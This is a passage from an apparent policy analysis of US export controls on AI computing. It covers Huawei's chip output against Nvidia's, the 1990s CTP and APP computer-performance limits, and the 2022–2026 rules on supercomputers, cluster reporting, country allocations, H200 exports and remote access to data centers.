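These percentages leave out other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, and other American ones, such as Google, so they do not measure China's share of world computing capacity. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80 percent of China's domestic AI computing production, which would put the national total for 2026 at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Even if the rest of the world produced only Nvidia's chips, China's share of new production would be under 5 percent.

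China's share of installed capacity is probably higher, because it also includes years of imported chips. Patel and colleagues put the US share above 70 percent in 2025, so China's must have been below 30 percent. Imports could raise China's share quickly. McGuire considers a scenario in which Nvidia sells China 3 million H200s in one year. Together, those chips would have more than three times the computing rate of all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

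### Whether volume can close the gap

In June 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the People's Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, that Huawei's individual chips were a generation behind American ones, but that clusters could make up for this and achieve practical results. According to Epoch AI, Huawei expects to double the performance of its chips in each of the next two generations and to increase its largest scale-up domain from 8,192 chips to 15,488 in late 2027.

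Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China was going to win the AI race, and pointed to its lower energy costs and lighter regulation. Huang has a clear commercial interest in looser export controls. *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026) reports that he now faces questions in Congress about export controls and about his 11-day resignation.

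Electricity is unlikely to limit Huawei at present. The 1.5 million chips expected in 2026 would need about 2.2 gigawatts if each drew as much power as a chip in CloudMatrix, including its share of the system. China has more than 3,000 gigawatts of generating capacity. Cheap power makes inefficient chips more practical to use, but it does not increase the number of chips Huawei can make.

Price also makes the gap look smaller. Epoch AI assumes an Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much computing per dollar, but the two chips have the same memory bandwidth per dollar. A Chinese company might therefore get similar value from either chip for serving models, if it could buy enough of them and the software worked equally well.

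Huawei's software does not yet work as well as Nvidia's. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia. The export controls may help Huawei improve its software, because they push Chinese developers onto its chips, and those developers find problems that Huawei can then fix. American AI companies have helped Nvidia in much the same way.

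It is also uncertain how well the largest systems will perform. In an Nvidia rack, every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei cannot offer this across 8,192 chips, so data between distant chips must pass through shared parts of the network. Huawei's advertised link speed is the rate at which a chip can send data into that network, and the company has not published the figures needed to judge how much of that speed is available between distant chips.

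The strongest argument for Huawei is probably the growth of Chinese memory production. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will increase its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. For chips with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI divides the gap with Nvidia into the amount of usable memory and the computing power paired with each gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

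2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Nvidia's advantage in memory shrinks by more than 80 percent, but its advantage in computing per gigabyte more than triples, so the overall gap only halves. By 2028, slower chips would again be a large part of Huawei's problem. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, still less than a fifth of Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

Smuggling would not close the gap between Huawei and Nvidia either. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get from Chinese suppliers, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's. McGuire calculates that even if Huawei increased its chip production a hundredfold by 2027, its computing output would be less than half of Nvidia's.

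These forecasts rest on many assumptions, and the Commerce Department's low figure for 2025 is a reason for caution. But an error of that size would not change the result, because quadrupling Epoch AI's 2026 estimate would bring Huawei to only about 15 percent of Nvidia. Those who expect limited chip volume to keep China far behind in total capacity have a much stronger case than those who don't.

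The case that chip supply is the limit is weaker on the size of a single system. McGuire argues that Huawei could build only about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027 even in the aggressive scenario, against almost 300,000 Nvidia racks. This comparison is misleading because a SuperPoD holds 114 times as many chips as a rack. A 90-day training run of 10^26 operations at 40 percent utilization would take about 32,000 H100-equivalents, or eight SuperPoDs if they reached that utilization. A country can therefore be very short of chips overall and still have enough for several runs of this size.

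### What the short lag of Chinese models can show

Chinese models are closer to American ones than one might expect from these production figures. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on benchmark scores. This is evidence against any claim that the controls keep Chinese models years behind, but it is much weaker evidence on whether Huawei's clusters can replace Nvidia's chips.

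A benchmark score does not show which chips a developer used. Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in foreign data centers until November 2026 without breaking US export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, and others may have used smuggled ones. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek still generated most of its output on Western hardware. A model trained or served this way shows that developers could get around the controls, but it is not evidence that weaker Chinese chips were enough.

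Developers can also save computing power through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This lets a company follow the leaders closely without repeating all of their experiments. Distillation could keep the lag short even if the gap in computing power were growing.

The lag also measures only the quality of the best model. A chip shortage may instead limit how many experiments a company can run, how many users it can serve and how quickly it can answer them. Better evidence about Huawei's systems would come from a leading model that its developer trained from scratch on Chinese-made chips, without distillation, and then served to many users on the same hardware.

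## Earlier controls that measured whole computers

Scoring whole computers predates scoring single chips. From 1991, the US decided whether a computer needed an export license by adding up the performance of its processors. These limits became hard to defend later in the 1990s, as buyers learned to build fast computers by linking ordinary ones that needed no license.

### How the 1990s score counted processors

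The score, Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), was measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (later renamed BIS), sets out the calculation.

The exporter first multiplied each processor's speed by a factor for the size of the numbers it handled:

factor = 1/3 + (bit length ÷ 96)

A 64-bit operation therefore counted in full and a 32-bit operation counted for two thirds. (Under TPP, the 32-bit operation counts for half as much as the 64-bit one.) The exporter then ranked the processors from fastest to slowest and combined them:

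CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + C₃ × TP₃ + …

TP is a processor's adjusted speed, and C is a coefficient that reduces the contribution of every processor after the first. When processors did not share memory, C was 0.75 for the 2nd to 32nd processors, 0.60 for the 33rd to 64th, 0.45 for the 65th to 256th and 0.30 after that. Links slower than 20 megabytes per second reduced C in proportion, although the 2nd to 12th processors kept the full 0.75 if they scored more than 50 Mtops each.

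Suppose a computer had 512 processors of 100 Mtops each, with links of at least 20 megabytes per second:

CTP = 100 × (1 + 31 × 0.75 + 32 × 0.60 + 192 × 0.45 + 256 × 0.30) ≈ 20,700

Simple addition would give 51,200, so the formula counted about 40 percent of the machine's combined peak. With links half as fast, the score would fall to about 10,800, or 21 percent. Unlike aggregate TPP, CTP therefore roughly accounted for the time that processors lose to communication.

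The allowance was crude. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, recounts that experts who met in 1997 found that real performance differed from the score by up to a factor of two. The score depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored the time it took to fetch data from memory.

Exporters also calculated CTP separately for each computer on a local area network, such as office workstations on Ethernet, rather than for the network as a whole. However, the Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001) did cover some parts under ECCN 4A003, including circuit boards specially designed to be combined into a computer above the limit and, in paragraph 4A003.g, certain equipment for linking computers. Neither provision covered a standard workstation below the limit.

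Upgrades were another difficulty. An exporter that applied for a license to add 140,000 Mtops to a customer's 69,000-Mtops system had to declare the total of 209,000, so officials could judge the final machine. But they saw the total only if the new parts needed a license. *Concerns Over High Performance*, part of a congressional investigation of technology transfers to China, describes a Defense Department warning about this and explains that a buyer could order a system below the 7,000-Mtops limit and later add processors of under 2,000 Mtops without anyone having to notify the government.

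### Which computers the US could still control

The Commerce and Defense Departments sponsored a Stanford University study of whether such limits still made sense. In that study, *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) argued that the limits made sense only if important military problems required powerful computers, countries of concern could work on those problems, and governments could control the computers.

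For the last condition, the researchers looked at how companies sold and used each machine. A computer that needed liquid cooling was harder to move unnoticed than one that fitted under a desk. Manufacturers could track a few dozen machines but not tens of thousands, and their estimates of where tracking became difficult ranged from about 200 units to several thousand. Sales through dealers made tracking harder, as did designs that let owners add processors themselves.

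Some powerful multiprocessor servers already failed these tests. Silicon Graphics' Challenge series held up to 36 processors, and dealers had sold thousands of cabinets that buyers could add processors to later. Goodman and colleagues put the lowest limit the US could enforce in mid-1995 at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops. They expected it to rise to about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000. They also found a group of military research applications that needed about 7,000 Mtops or more, so the government had little time in which it could enforce a limit low enough to cover them.

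Clusters of workstations could not be controlled, because buyers could get every part on the open market and download the software free, but the researchers chose not to base the limit on them. The networks between workstations were 10 to 100 times worse than the links inside integrated machines, in both speed and delay. About 16 workstations could match an integrated system on many problems, but clusters did poorly on others, such as weather prediction, where the processors had to exchange data often. A limit on integrated machines therefore still denied buyers capabilities that clusters could not provide.

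Goodman and colleagues warned that the controls could fail if the industry moved from powerful individual machines to "basically uncontrollable building blocks" that buyers could combine.

Their study also describes earlier attempts at what Huawei is doing now. Soviet engineers combined many modest processors because their country could not make fast ones. The most powerful Soviet machine to reach series production, the ten-processor Elbrus-2, reached only 94 million floating-point operations per second. The researchers judged that the Soviet program had produced a wide range of designs but few usable machines. India did better with commercial Western processors. Its Param 8600 used 64 of them to reach 1.5 billion operations per second, and institutes in India and abroad installed more than 30 Param systems. Indian developers had turned to this approach partly because export controls placed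 conditions on foreign supercomputers. The two cases suggest that access to good processors mattered at least as much as the ability to combine them.

### Why the limits kept rising

The US raised its limits almost a thousandfold in ten years. The table lists the main steps. "Tier 3" was a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel.

| Year | Limit (Mtops) | What it applied to |
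|---|---|---|
| Before 1994 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| 1996 | 2,000 | License for military buyers in tier 3 |
| 1996 | 7,000 | License for civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| 2000 | 28,000 | License for all buyers in tier 3 |
| 2003 | 190,000 | General limit, except for embargoed and sanctioned countries |

The government raised the limit mainly because ordinary computers kept catching up to it. In August 2000, the White House set it at 28,000 Mtops because it expected eight-processor computers of 26,000 Mtops to be widely sold by early 2001. A lower limit would have required licenses for machines that companies planned to make by the tens of thousands each month.

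Each increase also released computers with known military uses. GAO counted 172 military applications that had run on computers of up to 28,000 Mtops. Of these, 47 had run on computers between 20,000 and 28,000 Mtops, the range that the August 2000 decision opened to civilian buyers in tier 3.

Officials disagreed about whether the evidence justified these increases. GAO's *Export Controls*, an earlier review from 1998, found that the Stanford study had been a key element in the 1996 decision, but that it neither offered empirical evidence that the computers were uncontrollable nor assessed what countries of concern could do with them. That year, Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer published a follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, which concluded that hardware controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past".

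By December 2000, GAO had gone further than the Stanford researchers and called the system ineffective. Buyers could link uncontrolled computers into clusters of about 70,000 Mtops, two and a half times the new limit. Lawrence Livermore, a government laboratory, estimated that linking added only 10 to 30 percent to the cost of the computers, and warned that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security". It also found that clusters performed at best about a third as well as the leading purpose-built parallel machines, and officials at Los Alamos, another government laboratory, said clusters were harder to run than to build.

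Some controls still had a point despite the clusters. Some problems could not be divided among many computers, and others, such as certain battlefield tasks, needed answers faster than a cluster could produce them. A Defense Department official wanted to keep controlling the specialised supercomputers that could handle such work. Industry experts put the market for these at about 300 machines a year, few enough to track.

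One alternative GAO listed was to rate a computer by the highest performance it could reach with upgrades. A machine with four processor slots and one processor would count as a four-processor machine. This would have kept buyers from getting around the threshold by adding processors, but critics pointed out that buyers could still connect several complete computers after delivery.

BIS's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) announced the last large increase in CTP limits, to 190,000 Mtops. BIS replaced the CTP measure less than three years later.

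### Adjusted Peak Performance

The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), came from an agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, as BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) records. It is simpler than CTP and counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

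R is the peak rate of each processor, in trillions of operations per second. The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers, and 0.3 for all other processors. The result is in weighted teraFLOPS (WT).

APP gave ordinary processors less weight than vector processors. BIS's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains that CTP had significantly overstated the performance of systems built from ordinary processors compared with vector supercomputers. APP let BIS concentrate on the specialised machines that were still controllable.

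The guide's example of the Cray XT3 supercomputer shows the calculation. Each of its processors runs at 2.6 billion cycles per second and completes two operations per cycle:

R = 2.6 × 2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0052

APP of one processor = 0.3 × 0.0052 = 0.00156 WT

APP of 1,024 processors = 1,024 × 0.00156 ≈ 1.6 WT

The 1,024-processor Cray in the guide has an APP of about 1.6 WT, roughly twice the 0.75 WT limit BIS first set in ECCN 4A003. The guide then scores a cluster of four-processor servers joined by Ethernet, with processors of the same speed. The cluster's APP is 0.00624 WT, the score of one server, however many servers the buyer connects. A cluster with 1,024 processors would have the same theoretical peak as the Cray but a score 256 times lower.

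BIS added together the performance of processors joined by a manufacturer's proprietary high-performance network, but not of those joined by industry-standard networks such as Ethernet and InfiniBand. This exclusion mattered little when standard networks were slow, but DeepSeek trained its V3 model on servers joined by InfiniBand.

In 2023, BIS contrasted 3A090 with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which measures multiple chips together. But under the 2006 guidance, APP would not cover a modern AI cluster as a whole. An H100 has a peak of 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, according to Nvidia's specifications, so a server with eight of them has an APP of about 161 weighted teraflops (WT). A cluster of 10,000 H100s in such servers, joined by InfiniBand, would have the same APP.

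A second gap in the formula is that a processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero, as does any system built from such processors. AI models rarely need 64-bit arithmetic, so a designer could leave out those circuits with little loss of AI performance. APP remains in force for general computers, and AMD (2026) still publishes the figure for its server processors.

### The supercomputer rule of October 2022

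When BIS created 3A090, it also introduced the supercomputer end-use rule, which concerns whole systems. The rule requires a license for many chips and computers, including some below every 3A090 threshold, if the seller knows that the buyer will use them in a supercomputer in a restricted country. It first applied to China and Macau, and in 2023 BIS extended it to all countries under a US arms embargo.

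A system counts as a supercomputer if it has a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaFLOPS in 64-bit (double-precision) arithmetic, or at least 200 in 32-bit (single-precision) arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. The H100's peak is 67 trillion operations per second at either precision, so the number of chips needed is

64-bit: 100,000 ÷ 67 ≈ 1,500

32-bit: 200,000 ÷ 67 ≈ 3,000

A system has to meet only one of the conditions, so about 1,500 H100s count as a supercomputer. The 64-bit figure assumes that the chip uses its matrix circuits. Without them, its peak is 34 trillion operations per second, and a buyer would need about 2,900 chips to reach the threshold. Both counts are far below the tens of thousands of chips that developers use to train the most advanced models.

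Nvidia's H800, a slower chip made for China, has very little 64-bit speed but keeps the H100's 32-bit speed, so it takes about 3,000 H800s to meet the definition. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of them, whose combined 32-bit peak of about 137 petaFLOPS was too low to meet the definition.

The H20 has a reported 32-bit peak of 44 trillion operations per second, so about 4,500 H20s would count as a supercomputer, even though 3A090 did not restrict the H20 itself. The supercomputer rule could therefore restrict a large system of permitted chips, which the per-chip thresholds cannot do. But it measures AI performance poorly. Those 4,500 H20s have less than half the aggregate TPP of 1,500 H100s.

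The volume limit creates another weakness. A room 80 feet square and 6.5 feet high has a volume of 41,600 cubic feet. At 32 chips per rack, 1,500 H100s fill 47 racks. If each rack and its share of the aisles need 16 square feet, the racks take up about an eighth of that room's floor, so a normal cluster falls well within the limit.

A buyer could avoid the definition by spreading the racks out, which would require more floor space and cable but sacrifice almost no performance. To keep every space of this size below 1,500 chips, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about 43,000 square feet of floor at the same height, or three quarters of an American football field. The chips within each server would stay as close together as before. An extra 60 metres of optical cable between servers would delay a signal by about 0.3 microseconds, compared with a theoretical time of about 121 microseconds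 for each exchange between DeepSeek's servers.

This calculation assumes that officials measure the space as a simple box. If they could leave out the empty floor around the racks, spreading the system out would help much less.

The rule also depends on what the seller knows. A manufacturer that ships a complete supercomputer knows its configuration, and officials can assess the machine before it leaves. A company that sells a few hundred chips may not know what system they will go into, so a buyer can assemble a large machine from parts that no seller had reason to withhold.

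The speed of rulemaking matters for the same reason. BIS defended its short notice in October 2022 partly by arguing that a six-month delay would have let buyers in China stockpile parts for future supercomputers.

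## Rules that limit total computing capacity

The 2022 supercomputer rule covers whole systems, but it measures 32-bit and 64-bit performance within a physical volume, which suits AI poorly. Since 2023, the US government has written four other rules that measure total AI computing capacity more directly. The table shows what each rule counts and the boundary within which it counts. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, so the figures apply to either chip.

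| Rule | What counts | Boundary | Limit in H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | Peak operations per second | Machines on a fast network in one data center | About 50,500 at 8 bits (reporting only) |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | TPP of imported chips | One country over three years | About 49,900 |
| H200 rule, January 2026 | TPP of one product | All exports to China and Macau | Half of US shipments |
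| Remote access rule, November 2026 | TPP available to customers from China and other listed places | One data center or several linked ones | About 760 |

### The 2023 reporting test for clusters

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make companies report any large computing cluster they owned or were building, with its location and total computing power. It did not limit the size of a cluster. Until the department wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if its machines met three conditions:

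- They stood together in a single data center.
- They shared a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, whether they connected directly or through other machines.
- They had a combined theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

The order did not specify a bit length for its threshold of 10^20 operations per second. A GB300 NVL72 rack performs 1,080 petaFLOPS in 4-bit arithmetic but only about 180 in 16-bit arithmetic, so reaching the threshold would take 93 racks at 4 bits or 556 at 16 bits. TPP avoids most of this ambiguity because it multiplies each speed by its bit length. At 8 bits, the order's threshold corresponds to an aggregate TPP of 800 million.

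The test made the cluster's owner responsible for reporting, and the owner knows exactly how many chips the cluster has. Under the supercomputer rule, a chip seller often has to guess that number.

However, an owner could have avoided the test with little loss of training speed by using slower links between parts of the cluster. For example, the owner of 50,500 H100s could have divided them into two halves and given each eight-chip server a link to the other half of just under 100 gigabits per second, or 12.5 gigabytes per second (GB/s). When training a model with 700 billion parameters, the two halves would exchange about 1.4 terabytes of corrections after each step, which the roughly 3,150 servers in each half could send in 0.04 seconds. A step of 60 million tokens would take about 0.75 seconds of computing, so the slower links would slow training by at most 5 percent. Putting the halves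 in separate buildings would also have avoided the test, because the order counted only machines in a single data center.

Few companies had much reason to go to this trouble, since exceeding the threshold only meant they had to file a report. In September 2024, BIS proposed making the reports quarterly. The proposal kept the figure of 10^20 but raised the network condition to 300 gigabits per second, which would have made the threshold easier to avoid. President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, before BIS issued a final rule.

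### Country and company allocations under the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule five days before the order was revoked. The rule would have required a license for advanced AI chips almost everywhere and limited total purchases. SemiAnalysis describes three tiers of countries. The United States and 18 close allies had few restrictions, Macau and 23 countries under US arms embargoes remained largely cut off, and all other countries were in a middle tier with caps.

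The cap for most middle-tier countries was an aggregate TPP of 790 million for 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 H100s. BIS would have kept the running total as it granted licenses, so neither the chip seller nor the buyer would have needed to know what anyone else in the country had bought.

Small orders did not count toward the country's total. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. Thirty companies that each imported this maximum would have exceeded the country's three-year allocation in one year. BIS could have looked for buyers with the same owner, but 30 separately owned companies could still have rented their chips to one customer.

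Large cloud companies could instead apply to become validated end users, meaning that BIS would approve them in advance. For companies from the United States and the 18 allies, the limits were shares of the company's own worldwide AI computing capacity:

- no more than 25 percent outside the United States and the 18 allies
- no more than 7 percent in any one country in the middle tier
- for US companies, at least 50 percent in the United States

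A company with a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 of them in one middle-tier country, more than that country's own allocation. Companies from the middle tier could apply for separate allocations, which would have reached about 320,000 H100s per country by the end of 2027.

Customers can use data centers in other countries, which makes it hard to limit computing capacity by national border. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, the approval conditions for data centers addressed part of this problem by closing a loophole that let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in foreign data centers. In practice, the loophole stayed open because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule.

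BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, including its control on model weights, the trained parameters of an AI model. Morrison Foerster notes that two parts survive: a license exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

### The limit of half of US shipments

The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips for China sets two ceilings for each chip and a limit on volume. BIS requires a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 is well below both, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, BIS's other example, has a TPP of about 20,920 based on AMD's published speed, just under the ceiling.

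The memory ceiling covers HBM inside the chip's package as well as memory outside it, so a designer cannot get below the limit by moving some memory elsewhere on the board. The applicant must also report the chip's interconnect bandwidth to BIS, but no ceiling applies to it, so a buyer with a license can connect H200s at full speed.

The volume limit is

A(China and Macau) ≤ 0.5 × A(United States)

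where A is the aggregate TPP of the product in the application. The left side covers exports to China and Macau. The right side covers shipments to US customers for use in the United States, from the product's first commercial shipment there until the date of the application. Because both sides use the same product, its TPP cancels out, and the formula simply limits exports to one chip for every two shipped to US customers.

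If Nvidia had shipped one million H200s to US customers, for example, it could export at most 500,000, with an aggregate TPP of 7.9 billion. To sell China 3 million H200s in one year, as in McGuire's scenario, Nvidia would need to have shipped at least 6 million to US customers.

The allowance also grows with US sales. An exporter that has used it up can apply again after shipping more chips to US customers, but only US shipments made before the application date count. Each product has its own allowance. BIS limits the policy to chips already on sale in the United States in January 2026, which should stop a manufacturer from launching new models to gain new allowances. It also asks applicants to explain any change in a chip's specifications since launch.

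Nvidia and AMD know how many chips they have shipped to US customers. A distributor might not, and would seem to need sales data from the manufacturer and other exporters to show that total exports are within the limit. BIS also requires an independent US laboratory to confirm the chips' performance by testing each shipment, or a sample of it, but the laboratory isn't responsible for adding up exports.

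The formula does not limit how many chips one Chinese customer can put in one place. An exporter could send the entire allowance to a single data center if officials approved the license. The US government may reject such an application, but it would base that decision on its judgement about the buyer, not on a numerical limit.

The limit on US shipments is also easier to check than what happens to the chips after delivery. BIS requires the applicant to list remote users from China and seven other places, and to show how the buyer will keep military users out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes these requirements as very difficult to verify inside China, because a buyer can redirect chips after import and hide the real user behind a shell company.

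### The limit on computing power for Chinese companies

The November 2026 rule counts the computing power that data centers provide to companies from China and certain other places. In Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), officials gave its purpose as preventing companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centers in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the term the administration now uses for AI.)

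The rule added section 744.24 to the export regulations. A supplier needs a license to ship covered AI hardware if it knows that a data center will use it to provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The section also counts companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. It applies to data centers worldwide, and officials review license applications case by case.

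According to Morrison Foerster, the section covers chips in 3A090, computers in 4A090, machines in the matching entries, and related software and technology. It does not cover HBM sold separately.

The license requirement applies to the hardware, even though the aim is to control its remote use. Some press coverage describes the rule as treating remote access itself as an export. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the law firm Wiley concludes more cautiously that the rule greatly narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing but does not completely overturn it.

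#### What 12 million TPP amounts to

At most 757 H200s fit under the line. The next table converts it into the systems described earlier.

| System | Aggregate TPP | Number needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| One H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 2.88 million | 4.2 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 4.32 million | 2.8 |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 4.79 million | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s | 32.4 million | 0.4 |

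A data center could thus provide Chinese customers with four GB200 racks but only two GB300 racks, although the two are equally fast in 16-bit arithmetic. The limit is less than half the Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance for a small buyer and about 1/67 of the 2023 reporting threshold at 8 bits.

A Chinese company could still do useful work within this limit. On 757 chips with the same performance as its H800s, DeepSeek's main training run for V3 would have taken about 147 days instead of 54. But a run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years on those chips at 40 percent utilization, so the limit rules out the largest training runs at a single site.

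The limit restricts training advanced models much more than running them, although Bureau of Industry and Security officials wrote that they wanted to restrict computing power at a level suitable for either. At the average rate of DeepSeek's H800s, 757 chips would produce 1.4 million tokens per second, enough to serve about 70,000 users at once at 20 tokens per second each.

TPP measures a rate, not an amount of work. A company that used 757 H200s for a whole year would get about 28 times as much computing as one that used 10,000 for a single day. Yet only the one-day rental would exceed the limit, unless BIS allows some form of averaging. A limit on total operations would be more sensible in these cases, but the operator would have to record how long each customer used the chips.

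BIS's explanation of the rule also leaves unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer separately or to all customers combined, since it refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to computing power for "companies". If the threshold applied to each customer separately, a data center could provide 757 H200s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies. An operator that wants to be safe will add up all the computing power it provides to companies from the listed places.

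The rule still depends on the per-chip thresholds, because the license requirement covers only hardware that falls under 3A090, 4A090 or a matching entry. A foreign data center with 50,000 H20s, which score too low for 3A090, would have an aggregate TPP of 118 million. That is almost ten times the rule's aggregate threshold, but section 744.24 would not require a license for chips outside those entries.

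#### When data centers count as linked

Section 744.24 adds up access across "linked data centers" to prevent an operator from staying under the limit by dividing its chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

This test depends on how the facilities work together, whereas the 2023 executive order used a network speed and counted only machines in one data center. An operator therefore cannot avoid the rule by using links of 99 gigabits per second, just under the order's threshold, or by moving half its chips to a nearby building. But it can be unclear which facilities the test covers, because almost all data centers have some connection to one another, and a cloud company may copy customers' files between sites without ever using the chips at those sites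 for the same task.

Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS might count them together. It also suggests they consider keeping the computing power used by customers from the listed places separate from the rest. This would make the total easier to calculate and might keep one site's Chinese customers from counting toward another site's total.

A company can serve a model from unlinked sites almost as efficiently as from a single site. DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and a server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so each server can hold a complete copy and answer users on its own. A Chinese company could rent 750 H200s from each of ten unrelated operators and, with some extra administration, serve as many users as it could with 7,500 chips at one site.

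Training over several sites is harder. If two sites with 750 H200s each trained the 700-billion-parameter model together, each step of 60 million tokens would take about 25 seconds of computing, but sending the corrections between the sites over a 100-gigabit link would take almost two minutes. If the sites exchanged corrections only every 20 steps, communication would add about 22 percent to the computing time, though the model might learn less from each step.

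Two sites that cooperated this way might well count as linked. But if separate companies owned them, the customer could connect them in its own software, and neither operator would necessarily know. How well the rule handles such cases depends largely on what counts as knowledge on a supplier's part.

#### What suppliers have to know

The Export Administration Regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts, so a chip seller cannot protect itself by refusing to ask who a data center's customers are.

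BIS expects data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including whether people in the listed places own or control them, directly or indirectly. The rule also covers indirect access, so it applies to rentals through a reseller if the supplier knows who will use the chips. A company that moved its headquarters from Shenzhen to Singapore might fall outside the definition if it also had no Chinese parent, but the move would give a supplier an obvious reason to ask more questions.

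The data center operator has the best information because it sets up customers' accounts and sees how many chips each customer uses. The exporter depends on what the operator tells it. Even the operator may see only part of a customer's computing power, and no one in the supply chain automatically sees the total that a Chinese company rents from unrelated providers. Section 744.24 does not appear to limit that total.

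Commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, are exempt. BIS considers them less of a security threat. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) adds that the customer must use the exempt access only for such systems and that reporting requirements apply. The exemption is hard to check from a chip's specifications, because the same H200 can run a recommender system and later train a language model. The operator would need to know something about the customer's software, or at least notice a change in how the customer used the network and the chips.

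BIS now requires a license to send covered chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which it considers to have an above-average risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if suppliers meet reporting requirements. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). For other buyers in these countries, the per-chip threshold determines whether a license is necessary, regardless of quantity.

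BIS also threatened consequences for governments that tolerate evasion, including restrictions on imports from their countries and tighter controls on chip exports to them. This gives those governments a reason to watch data centers that US officials cannot easily inspect.

#### Changes of use and the 90-day deadline

A data center may have no Chinese customers when it buys its chips and take some on a year later. Section 744.24 covers such changes after delivery as well as the original sale, whereas the controls of the 1990s could miss them.

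The legal basis is the regulations' definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in an item's end use even if the item stays in the same building. If a data center starts providing computing power above the threshold to companies from the listed places, the party making the change needs a license. Morrison Foerster explains that this applies even if that party had no role in the original purchase. A company that bought used H200s from another operator could need a license even if it never dealt with Nvidia.

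The rule also does not apply the "de minimis" test. If a server maker in Taiwan puts a covered US-origin chip into its own machine, the chip is still controlled, however small its share of the machine's value.

Data centers that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule have until February 17, 2027 (90 days from November 19, 2026) to obtain a license if they want to continue. Applying by then does not appear to be enough, because the rule requires the operator to "obtain" the license. Officials will review applications case by case, so operators have no assurance of approval.

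Under the rule, an operator that continues without a license may "face future export restrictions", which suggests that BIS would mainly use the operator's need for more chips as leverage. This could work well against a growing cloud company that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips. It would be weaker against a company that already has all the chips it wants or plans to sell its business soon. The dispute over the legality of earlier deployments could also matter if BIS tried to punish an operator for past conduct.

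The rule also gives a 30-day allowance to some shipments that were already on their way. Companies have until January 19, 2027 to comment on the rule, and Morrison Foerster identifies the 12 million figure and the method for adding up linked sites as two of the main issues to raise. BIS could change either in a later version, but both are already in force.

#### Early responses

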